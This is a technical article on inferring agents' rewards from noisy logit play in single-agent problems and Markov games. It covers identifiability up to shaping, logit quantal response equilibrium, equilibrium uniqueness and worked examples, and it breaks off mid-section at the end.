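# Inferring agents' rewards from logit quantal response play in Markov games

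## One agent: what noisy optimal behaviour reveals about its reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer has a record of what the agent did in each situation, assumes that the choices served some goal, and infers a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. Econometricians study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, using it to analyse decisions such as when to retire or whether to have a child.

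Both fields have extended their methods to settings with several agents. The usual model is the Markov game, in which all agents act at once in each state, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Real players do not always pick their best action, and logit quantal response equilibrium is a common model of such play. In this equilibrium, each agent's log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference in the two actions' expected values, given how the others play, divided by the agent's noise level. How much of each agent's reward can an observer recover from such play?

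The single-agent case already gives much of the answer for games, because each player solves a single-agent decision problem when the other players' strategies are fixed. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) explains this for firms in a market, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds its results for two-player games on single-agent results.

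Past behaviour is enough to predict future behaviour as long as nothing changes, but estimating the reward helps predict how agents would respond to a change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data contain almost no variation in the tax. To predict the effect of a lower tax, economists had to estimate what car owners value and then compute how they would behave under the new rules.

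### The agent's problem

In each period, the agent is in one of M states, s, and picks one of A actions, a. It receives the reward r(s,a), and the transition law P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s'. A reward one period later is worth γ times as much today, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

An agent that maximises only discounted reward will, ties aside, always take the same action in a given state, so its behaviour reveals little about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any observed behaviour, as does a reward that gives any positive amount for the observed action and zero for the others. The observer learns which action is best, but not by how much. If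 the agent is noisy, and takes better actions more often but not always, the frequencies measure how much better those actions are.

The standard way to model the noise is to add an entropy bonus to the agent's reward. The entropy of a policy π in state s is H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The agent maximises the expected sum, over dates t, of γ^t [r(s,a) + λH(s)], where the temperature λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The agent almost always picks the best action when λ is near zero and picks almost at random when λ is large.

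Let V(s) be the soft value, the most that the agent can expect from state s onwards with the bonus included, and let

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

be the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. In state s the agent then chooses probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)]. At the maximum, a little more probability must be worth the same on every action, so Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) is the same number for all a. That number is V(s), and since the probabilities sum to one,

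V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

These are the soft Bellman equations and the logit choice rule (called "softmax" in machine learning). Because γ is below one, they have exactly one solution for each reward.

### Running the equations backwards

Now suppose that the observer knows π, P, γ and λ, and wants r. The observer can learn π and P from a long enough record of play. A logit agent eventually tries every action in every state if every state can be reached from every other, so simple counts converge to the true probabilities. The remaining question is whether only one reward fits those probabilities, which is a matter of identification rather than sample size. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) call two candidate explanations observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities in every state,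 and call a model identified if no two different candidates are equivalent.

Taking logarithms in the choice rule and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The policy determines the first term, but the data don't determine V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal and v is the agent's soft value. Replacing V with v gives the action values Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting these into the soft Bellman equation gives v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation, and since the equation has only one solution, v is the soft value.

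Counting unknowns gives the same result. There are MA rewards, but the policy has only M(A − 1) free numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The policy therefore leaves M numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The formula also takes λ as known. Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number does not change any choice probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to one and measuring rewards in those units.

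### The missing numbers are a shaping potential

Take the true reward r with its soft value V, and another reward r' that fits the same policy with soft value V'. Subtract one inversion from the other and write h = V' − V. The policy term cancels:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + h(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) h(s').

This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell had introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a way to add hints to a reward without changing the best policy. The reason it works is a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose that the agent receives h(s) on leaving a state and pays γh(s') for the state that it enters. Along any path the payment at one date cancels the receipt at the next, and the discounted total is h of the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which h is constant. (In a game the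 same operation works on each agent's reward separately.)

Ng, Harada and Russell studied agents without noise and proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour when nothing else is known about the environment. In a single known environment, many more rewards are consistent with a noise-free agent's behaviour. For the logit agent, the inversion shows that behaviour determines the reward up to shaping once λ is fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite tables to general state and action spaces over a finite horizon, where behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined on state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero.

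The cancellation holds under any transition law if the reward term depends on the state the agent actually enters. But the inversion produces a reward of the form r(s,a), in which that term is already averaged over next states under the original law. If the law changes, that average is wrong. Rawat and Rust stress that, as a result, two rewards that fit today's behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour in a new environment.

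### Two rewards, one policy

A driver works in two districts, North and South. At each date the driver chooses which district to be in at the next date, and always ends up there. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Reward A gives log 3, about 1.10, each time the driver chooses North and 0 each time the driver chooses South, whichever district the driver is in now. Reward B depends only on the driver's current district, and gives 2 log 3, about 2.20, for each date in North and 0 for each date in South.

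| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| In South, choose South | 0 | 0 |
| In South, choose North | 1.10 | 0 |
| In North, choose South | 0 | 2.20 |
| In North, choose North | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Soft value of South | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Soft value of North | 2.77 | 4.97 |
| Chance of choosing North, from either district | 75% | 75% |

Under A the two districts have the same soft value, so the log-odds of choosing North equal the payment, log 3, and the odds are three to one. Under B the payment is the same whichever way the driver turns, but North is worth 2.20 more than South from the next date on. Discounted by half, this difference is also log 3, so the odds are the same as under A. The shaping potential that turns A into B is h(South) = 0 and h(North) = 2.20, the difference between the soft values.

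However many driving records an observer has, they cannot distinguish a driver who likes choosing North from one who likes being there. Reward A is also λ log π plus a constant, which the inversion gives when V is set to a constant. An observer can construct such a reward from any policy, and it always describes an agent with no reason to look ahead. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the econometric version of this point, which is that every dynamic model of choice has a static model that fits equally well, so an observer cannot infer the discount factor from choices alone.

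### Private shocks instead of a taste for randomness

Economists derived the same equations from a different explanation of the noise. In their model, each action's payoff is r(s,a) plus a shock ε(a), drawn anew each period. The agent sees the shock but the observer does not. The agent picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so its choices look random to the observer even though it makes no mistakes and has no preference for randomness.

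Suppose the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution with scale λ, shifted to have mean zero. A Gumbel variable with location ν lies below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − ν)/λ)). The largest of several lies below x only if all of them do, so its probability of lying below x is the product of theirs, which has the same form with location λ log Σ exp(ν/λ). *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) gives this proof in one line for scale one. The expected value of the best option is therefore λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is again the soft value, and the probability that action a is best is the logit probability.

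The entropy bonus that one field adds for randomness is, in the other, the average of the payoffs that the observer cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the expected payoff of an option given that it has the highest payoff. In the present notation, the expected shock of a chosen action is −λ log π(a|s). An action with a probability of one in twenty is chosen only when its shock is large, about 3.0 on average at λ = 1. Averaged over the actions that the agent takes, the expected shock is −λ Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is the entropy bonus λH(s).

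The two accounts give the same choice probabilities under every reward and transition law, so choice data cannot distinguish them. They differ as psychological explanations, and Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They also warn that some softmax models in the literature are different from this one. An early Bayesian method applies the logit rule to values from the ordinary Bellman equation, as if the agent expected to make no errors in future, and the inversion above does not hold for that method without modification.

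Econometricians studied this inversion first, because their models use the same equations. Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that, for a fixed shock distribution, choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions. With Gumbel shocks, their inversion is the log-odds formula Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)), where a₀ is any reference action. Magnac and Thesmar then showed that if the discount factor, the shock distribution and the agent's preferences for one reference action, now and in the future, are fixed, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. If any of these changes, other rewards can fit the data equally well. Their list is longer than the M free numbers above because it includes γ and the shape of the noise, which the logit model assumes.

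In the stationary problem, fixing the reference action's reward comes to the same thing as choosing V. If r(s,a₀) is known in every state, the inversion for a₀ becomes

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a₀) V(s'),

which is M linear equations in M unknowns with one solution. The usual choice is r(s,a₀) = 0. For the driver, setting the reward of choosing South to zero in both districts yields reward A, even if B is the truth. The fit is perfect either way, so nothing in the data would warn the observer.

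Translating between the two literatures mostly means matching their terms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) was an early attempt to do this, and the survey by Rawat and Rust is the most complete recent one.

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamic discrete choice |
|---|---|
| Policy, π | Conditional choice probabilities |
| Reward, r | Per-period utility or payoff |
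| Temperature, λ | Scale of the Gumbel shocks |
| Entropy bonus, λH | Expected shock of the chosen action |
| Soft Q-function, Q | Choice-specific value function |
| Soft value, V | Expected value before the agent sees the shocks |
| Soft Bellman equation | Smoothed Bellman equation |
| Freedom to shape the reward | Freedom to set the reference action's utility |
| Imitation learning | Reduced-form estimation |

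One word needs care: to an economist a "policy" is usually something that a government does.

### A second environment

The best-known remedy that assumes nothing about the reward itself is to watch the agent, or another with the same reward and temperature, under a second transition law or discount factor. Each environment gives its own inversion for the same r, so subtracting one from the other removes r and leaves MA linear equations in the 2M unknown soft values. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough, these equations fix the reward up to an added constant, which choices cannot reveal. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the environments differ enough exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2M − 1. The driver example meets this condition. If choosing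 North succeeds only half the time and otherwise leads to South, a driver with reward A still chooses North 75% of the time, and one with reward B 63%. If instead γ rises to 0.8, the figures are 75% and 85%. Changing only the discount factor suffices when the agent's actions shift the next state in enough independent directions, which means that the matrix formed by subtracting one action's transition matrix from each of the others and stacking the results has rank M − 1. When the probabilities are estimated, nearly failing these conditions is also a problem, since Cao and colleagues note that a badly conditioned system magnifies small errors in the policies and transition laws. Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of environments is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state, because a reward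 for sunshine is then the same whatever the agent does and never affects its choices.

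## Logit quantal response equilibrium in static and Markov games

A single agent faces fixed rewards and a fixed transition law, but in a game both depend on what the other agents do, and those agents are responding in turn. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) handled this by having each player choose noisily based on expected payoffs and requiring those payoffs to be consistent with the other players' noisy choices.

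They studied games that players play once, with no state. Agent i receives r_i(a,b) when it takes action a and the others take joint action b. If the others follow the policy π_-i, action a is worth

Q_i(a) = Σ_b π_-i(b) r_i(a,b).

A logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that

π_i(a) = exp(Q_i(a)/λ_i) / Σ_a' exp(Q_i(a')/λ_i)

holds for all agents at once. The formula looks like a solution but is really a set of simultaneous equations, because Q_i depends on the other agents' policies and theirs depend on π_i. "Logit" refers to the Gumbel shocks that produce this formula. McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition also allows other shock distributions.

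In a Nash equilibrium, each player uses only actions that are best replies to the others, whereas a logit player uses every action with positive probability and responds to the size of a payoff difference as well as its sign. A logit player's behaviour can therefore reveal changes in its own rewards that would not affect its Nash behaviour. For example, suppose that player 1 wins 1 if the two players choose the same action, and player 2 wins 1 if they choose differently. Both players mix evenly in the Nash equilibrium. If player 1's prize for matching on the first action rises to 9, player 1 still mixes evenly in the new Nash equilibrium, because its probabilities have to keep player 2 indifferent and player 2's payoffs have not changed. In the logit QRE at λ = 1, player 1 chooses the first action 89% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*,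 report that payoff changes with no effect on Nash predictions often have large effects on laboratory subjects' behaviour, and that quantal response can explain these effects.

Logit play can also be far from Nash play, because players react to each other's noise. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it takes a small bonus from the other. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the Nash equilibrium is at the lowest permitted claim, but Goeree and colleagues note that for some parameter values the logit equilibrium puts almost all probability near the highest. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise parameter λ goes to zero, though not necessarily all of them.

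### Adding a state

In a Markov game, fix the other agents' policies and agent i faces a single-agent problem. Its reward for an action is the averaged reward

r̄_i(s,a) = Σ_b π_-i(b|s) r_i(s,a,b),

and the same average gives its transition law,

P̄_i(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π_-i(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b).

The single-agent equations then apply with these two quantities in place of r and P:

Q_i(s,a) = r̄_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P̄_i(s'|s,a) V_i(s'),

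V_i(s) = λ_i log Σ_a exp(Q_i(s,a)/λ_i),

π_i(a|s) = exp((Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s))/λ_i).

A set of policies is a logit QRE of the Markov game if these equations hold for every agent in every state. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment and takes as given the policies they actually follow.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, had already extended quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves. They treat each of a player's decision points as a separate agent with that player's payoff, who chooses noisily given how all the other agents behave, including those acting for the same player at later moves. The equations above also add fresh noise at every decision, but their soft value includes the entropy bonus from later decisions, whereas the 1998 version counts only the expected payoff.

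A choice among three options, A, B and C, that all pay zero shows the difference. If the player chooses among them directly, each has probability one third. Suppose instead that the player chooses first between A and moving on, and then between B and C, with no discounting in between. In the 1998 version, moving on is worth zero, like A, so the player takes A half the time. With the soft value, moving on is worth λ log 2, so the player moves on with probability two thirds, and each option again has probability one third. McKelvey and Palfrey treated this sensitivity to how a game is laid out as a prediction of their theory, and found that it agreed with some experiments.

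*Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the soft value, with all temperatures set to one, and points out that earlier definitions of a Markov quantal response equilibrium are inconsistent with it. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of how several language models can coordinate, applies the logit rule to action values that leave out future entropy bonuses. The two versions still go by similar names, but the difference matters for inferring rewards because the single-agent inversion relies on the soft value.

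### Separate noise, separate policies

In a logit QRE, the probability of a joint action in state s is the product π_i(a|s) π_-i(b|s), and with three or more agents π_-i is itself a product of individual policies. Each agent sees only the state and its own shocks before it moves, so its action depends only on these. The definition that Goeree and colleagues restate makes shocks independent across players (though not necessarily across one player's actions), so the players' actions are independent given the state. Economists would call this a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, in which each player optimises given private information, and McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) showed in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* that the two descriptions are equivalent.

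The agents' actions can still be correlated over a whole record of play. Two firms may both advertise more in a boom, for instance, because both respond to the same state. But within a given state, one firm's action doesn't help predict what the other is doing at the same moment. If the agents also respond to something the observer has left out of the state, such as a traffic light, their recorded actions will be correlated within a state and the product form will fail. The product form holds again if the traffic light is included in the state.

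The product form makes estimation easier, since an observer can count each agent's actions separately. It also limits what the observer can learn from the joint distribution of actions. In each state, a general joint distribution over one agent's A actions and another's B actions has AB − 1 free parameters, but a product of two policies has only A + B − 2. With ten actions each, that is 18 parameters instead of 99.

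### Why an equilibrium exists

Replacing each agent's policy with its logit response to the others' policies maps one set of policies to another. A logit QRE is a fixed point of this map, meaning a set of policies, one per agent, that the map leaves unchanged. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. The policies over finitely many actions form a closed and bounded set, which is convex because averaging two policies gives another policy. In a one-shot game, the map is continuous because expected payoffs vary smoothly with the other agents' action probabilities, and logit responses vary smoothly with expected payoffs.

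In the Markov game, an agent's averaged reward and transition law vary continuously with the other agents' policies. When γ < 1, the soft Bellman equations have exactly one solution for each reward and transition law, and that solution varies continuously with them. The agent's response is therefore continuous, and Brouwer's theorem applies again. The argument works for any number of agents, any rewards and any positive temperatures, if there are finitely many states and actions. For agents whose policies depend on private histories, Xie and colleagues use Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional sets.

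The argument fails when λ = 0, because a best reply can jump from one action to another when the others' probabilities change slightly. The noise removes these jumps and gives each agent exactly one response to any given behaviour of the others. The game can still have several equilibria, because a single-valued map can have more than one fixed point.

### The matching game

Two players each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and both have temperature λ. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing the first action. To player 1 the first action is worth q and the other is worth 1 − q, so in equilibrium

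log(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/λ,

log(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1)/λ.

The two probabilities must be equal. If p were larger than q, player 2 would be responding to the larger probability and player 1 to the smaller, which would make q larger than p. Write x = 2p − 1, which is zero when the players mix evenly. The two equations become one:

x = tanh(x/(2λ)).

Even mixing, x = 0, is always a solution. The right-hand side of the equation has slope 1/(2λ) at zero and flattens as x moves away from zero in either direction. It therefore meets the line x once more on each side of zero exactly when 1/(2λ) > 1, or λ < 0.5.

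At λ = 0.25 there are three equilibria, in which each player chooses the first action with probability of about 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98. The players match 96% of the time in the two outer equilibria and half the time in the middle one. All three equilibria come from the same rewards and temperatures. When λ is 0.5 or higher, the players respond too weakly to each other to keep favoring one action, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both choose each action half the time.

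The game can have three logit equilibria even when it is not symmetric. If matching on the first action pays both players 1.1 instead of 1, there are still three equilibria at λ = 0.25, in which each player chooses the first action with probability about 0.02, 0.45 or 0.99. When λ is very high, play is close to even mixing. Lowering λ gradually from there now leads to the equilibrium at 0.99, whereas in the symmetric game the path splits three ways at λ = 0.5. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that in almost all games such a path selects one Nash equilibrium as λ falls to zero, though other logit equilibria can exist away from the path.

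A game with only one Nash equilibrium can have several logit equilibria. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) shows this for games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, suppose two players receive 10 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector receives 20 and a lone cooperator loses 0.1. Defecting is always better, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. At λ = 1, there is a logit equilibrium in which both players cooperate 16% of the time, and another in which one cooperates 45% of the time and the other 1%. When the other player hardly ever cooperates, defecting gains only about 0.1, so the first player is almost indifferent and cooperates often. This gives the other player a strong reason to defect. The asymmetric equilibria disappear when the temperature λ is above about 1.64, and they have also disappeared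 by the time it falls to 0.01.

### When there is only one equilibrium

Much of the inverse-learning literature relies on uniqueness. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) and Liao and colleagues claim it for two-player zero-sum games, where a short argument shows why it holds. Let r_1(a,b) and r_2(a,b) be the payoffs in a one-shot game when player 1 takes a and player 2 takes b, and suppose that (p,q) and (p',q') are both logit equilibria. The logit rule says that λ_1 log p(a) equals the expected payoff of a plus a constant. Subtract the same statement for p', multiply by p(a) − p'(a) and add over actions. The constants drop out because the differences in probability sum to zero. Doing the same for player 2 and adding the results gives

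λ_1 Σ_a (p − p')(log p − log p') + λ_2 Σ_b (q − q')(log q − log q')

= Σ_a Σ_b (p(a) − p'(a)) [r_1(a,b) + r_2(a,b)] (q(b) − q'(b)).

The left side is positive unless the two equilibria are the same, because a probability and its logarithm move in the same direction. In a zero-sum game r_1 + r_2 is zero, so the right side is zero and there can be only one equilibrium, whatever the two temperatures. In the matching game r_1 + r_2 is 2 on a match and 0 otherwise, and the right side is positive when both players shift towards the same action. Multiple equilibria therefore require some common interest that lets the players' shifts reinforce each other, and temperatures low enough for this reinforcement to outweigh the noise.

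Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved uniqueness for a larger class of games. In these games the players sit on a network, each plays a two-player game against every neighbour using the same action in all of them, and the players' payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights, always sum to zero. Uniqueness requires every temperature to be positive. Their existence result covers any game, not just this class.

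Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite that work for the claim that entropy regularization guarantees a unique equilibrium, and apply the claim to general-sum games. The general claim fails in their running example, a stag hunt in which two hunters receive 3 each if both go for the stag, 1 each if both go for hares, and 0 otherwise. The game has one equilibrium at the temperatures they use, but it has three if both temperatures are 0.25, with each hunter going for the stag with probability about 0.03, 0.13 or almost 1.

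For two-player zero-sum Markov games, uniqueness depends on how the entropy enters. Liao and colleagues define player 1's value as its expected discounted reward plus λ times its own entropy minus λ times player 2's, and player 2 minimises the same quantity. The whole game, bonuses included, is then zero-sum. Given the values of the next states, each state is a zero-sum game with one solution. Changing next-state values by some amount changes the value of the current state by at most γ times as much, so the values, and with them the policies, are unique. (*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) had shown that equilibria exist in such games and that convex optimisation can find them.)

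The logit QRE defined above need not be unique in a Markov game, even when rewards always sum to zero, because each agent counts only its own entropy bonus. Ignoring the other's bonus makes no difference in a one-shot game, where a player's action cannot affect the other's entropy. In a Markov game it can, by changing which state comes next. Suppose two players start in a state with no rewards. If they choose the same action, they move permanently to a calm state, where all rewards are zero. Otherwise they move permanently to a contest, where each player's first action takes a large amount from the other. In the contest both players almost always choose the first action, so their gains cancel and their entropy is close to zero. In the calm state each mixes evenly and collects a bonus of λ log 2 in every period. Both therefore want to match at the start, and with γ = 0.9 the equilibrium probability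 of the first action there is about 0.002, 0.5 or 0.998. Private shocks give the same result, since a player in the calm state can pick whichever action has the better shock.

Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium in some games with more general rewards. In their affine Markov games, each player has its own state, which the others cannot influence, and its reward is a constant plus a linear function of how often each player visits each state and takes each action. Let C be the matrix of all the linear coefficients. There is only one equilibrium if C + Cᵀ is negative semidefinite, meaning xᵀ(C + Cᵀ)x is at most zero for every vector x. Zero-sum games with two players and one state meet this condition because C + Cᵀ is zero for them, but the matching game does not.

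High enough temperatures guarantee a unique equilibrium in any game, but the general bounds on those temperatures are high. Xie and colleagues prove that, for N agents and rewards of size at most R, their version of the equilibrium is unique if every temperature exceeds N(2 − γ)R/(2(1 − γ)²). For the matching game this requires λ > 2, four times the true threshold. With two agents, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it requires λ > 110. The values of two actions then differ by at most 10, so no agent would choose one action more than about 1.1 times as often as another, and play would be almost random. Their sharper criterion requires every temperature to exceed a constant that measures how strongly the agents' incentives reinforce each other. For the matching game that constant is 0.5, the exact threshold. The constant is zero for one-shot zero-sum games and positive for the matching game,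 which is fully cooperative, although Xie and colleagues describe a constant of zero as full cooperation.

An observer does not need these uniqueness conditions to infer rewards from a single equilibrium. The equations for agent i hold at each equilibrium separately, and the other agents' observed policies determine agent i's averaged transition law. Uniqueness matters when the observer predicts behaviour from a reward, or when the data mix several equilibria.

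## What one observed equilibrium reveals about each agent's reward

At a logit QRE, each agent solves a single-agent problem in which the other agents' policies are part of the environment, so the single-agent inversion carries over. The logit rule gives

λ_i log π_i(a|s) = Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s),

where Q_i(s,a) is the averaged reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state under the averaged transition law. Writing out both averages and rearranging gives

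Σ_b π_-i(b|s) r_i(s,a,b) = λ_i log π_i(a|s) + V_i(s) − γ Σ_b π_-i(b|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) V_i(s').

Freihaut and Ramponi derive this equation for two players with a common temperature. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise reduce an N-agent problem to N single-agent problems.

The left side of the equation is agent i's reward averaged over the other agents' actions. If the observer knows the policies, P and the temperature, the only unknown on the right side is V_i. The individual rewards r_i(s,a,b) enter the equation only through this average, because agent i chooses before it sees what the others do.

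Conversely, if V_i is any function of the state and agent i's rewards have an average equal to the right side of the equation, then agent i's observed policy is its logit response to the others. If this holds for every agent, the observed policies are a logit QRE of the game with those rewards. So any set of policies that gives every action positive probability is a logit QRE of some game. Without restrictions on the rewards, an observer who sees only one set of policies cannot test whether the agents are in equilibrium.

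### Counting the unknowns

Agent i's reward has MAB entries, one for each state, own action and joint action of the others. Its policy supplies M(A − 1) independent equations. The difference is

MAB − M(A − 1) = M + MA(B − 1).

The first M free numbers are the values V_i(s), which are also free in the single-agent problem. The other MA(B − 1) arise only in games, because once V_i is fixed, the observer knows just one weighted sum of the B rewards for each state and own action, which leaves B − 1 of them free. Changing these B rewards by amounts that average to zero under the others' observed policies changes nothing the observer can see.

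Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, give the smallest interesting case, with two states, two own actions and two rival actions. One observed rival policy yields two equations for eight payoffs, which leaves six numbers undetermined. Two are the state values, and four describe how the payoffs depend on the rival's action. The second group dominates in larger games because B, the number of joint actions available to the other agents, grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three agents, ten states and five actions each, there are 40 equations for an agent's 1,250 rewards. Of the 1,210 undetermined numbers, 10 are state values and 1,200 describe how the rewards depend on the other agents' actions.

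Two agents together give M(A − 1) + M(B − 1) equations for 2MAB unknown rewards, or MAB if the game is zero-sum and one table serves both. In their February 2025 preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi instead count 2MA − 2 equations and (MAB)² rewards. Each agent's action probabilities sum to one in every state, so they should subtract M equations per agent rather than one. They should also double the size of the reward table rather than square it. Their conclusion that the rewards are underdetermined is still correct.

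### One policy, four attitudes

Suppose that a guest decides each week whether to go to a party, and another guest decides at the same moment. There is one state, and the first guest's temperature is 1. The first guest goes 73.1% of the time, and the second goes half the time. The log-odds of 0.731 are 1, so going must be worth 1 more than staying home on average. If g and k are the gains from going when the other guest goes and when the other stays home, the observer learns that

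0.5g + 0.5k = 1.

Many pairs satisfy this equation. The table gives four, each with the first guest's predicted behaviour if the other guest starts going 80% of the time.

| Gain if the other goes, g | Gain if the other stays home, k | Attitude to the other guest | Chance of going, other at 50% | Chance of going, other at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Enjoys the party only in company | 0.73 | 0.83 |
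| 0 | 2 | Enjoys the party only when the other is away | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | Indifferent to the other guest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | −3 | Loves company and hates going alone | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The first two guests have opposite attitudes to company, yet the same weekly record fits both perfectly. Recording who was at each party doesn't help tell them apart, because the first guest decides without knowing what the other will do. It goes 73.1% of the time whether or not the other goes. Liu and Lin make the same point about firms, where a payoff that depends heavily on whether a rival is in the market can look the same as one that doesn't depend on the rival at all.

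A bound on the rewards would narrow the range. If the observer knows that both gains lie between −3 and 3, then g must lie between −1 and 3. The prediction for the 80% case is then between 0.45 and 0.90, so the guest could still go either more or less often than before. To find g and k separately, the observer must either see how the first guest responds when the other follows a different policy, or assume something about the form of the reward, for example that the other guest's action adds the same amount whatever the first guest does.

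### What a pure Nash equilibrium leaves open

If the agents optimise without noise, the observer learns even less. Freihaut and Ramponi call a reward feasible for an observed Nash equilibrium if no agent could gain under it by changing its own policy alone. Suppose that the equilibrium is pure, and that in state s agent i always takes action a* and the others always take b*. Agent i's reward is feasible if there is a function V_i such that, for every state s and action a,

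r_i(s,a,b*) ≤ V_i(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b*) V_i(s'),

with equality when a = a*. These are M(A − 1) inequalities, where logit play supplies the same number of equations. They place no restriction at all on r_i(s,a,b) when b differs from b*. (The explicit formula in the appendix of the paper also sets these other rewards equal to the right side. This does not follow from the definition, and it would exclude the stag hunt that Freihaut and Ramponi use as an example.)

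If an observer of that stag hunt sees both hunters go for the stag, a reward is feasible as long as neither hunter would do better by switching to hares while the other still hunts the stag. Freihaut and Ramponi give two alternative games that meet this condition.

| Payoffs to hunters 1 and 2 | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
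| Hunter 1 stag, hunter 2 hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1 hare, hunter 2 stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure Nash equilibria | Both stag, or both hare | Both stag | Both stag, or one of each |

In the first alternative, going for the stag is always better, so the hare equilibrium disappears. The second alternative has two new equilibria in which the hunters split up, which neither hunter would accept in the true game.

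New equilibria can do harm if someone uses the inferred reward to train agents. Freihaut and Ramponi show this with a game in which two players each choose between two actions once and then stay in the resulting state forever. If the players choose the same action, each receives 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later date. If they choose different actions, they always receive 0. The observer sees both players choose the first action. One feasible reward gives 1 at every later date after a mismatch and −1 after both choose the second action. Under this reward, the two mismatches are also equilibria. Agents that learn one of them would receive nothing in the true game. With γ = 0.9, either player could gain 11 or 12 there by switching actions. The loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

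A feasible reward can still be useful in simple settings. Freihaut and Ramponi recorded two agents at a Nash equilibrium on a three-by-three grid, each heading for its own goal. They then changed how moves worked and compared agents that copied the recorded policies with agents trained on an inferred reward. Copying still worked reasonably well when some upward moves failed half the time. When an obstacle blocked the way, one of the copying agents never reached its goal, while agents trained on the inferred reward played better, especially with more data. Freihaut and Ramponi chose this reward from the feasible set by starting from a random reward and looking for a feasible one nearby that maximized what agents would lose by deviating, so the success depends on this selection rule as well as on the observed equilibrium.

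### The stag hunt with logit players

Logit players use every action, so each weight π_-i(b|s) in the averaged reward is positive and every reward has some influence on behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi's characterization for this case solves the inversion for a single entry:

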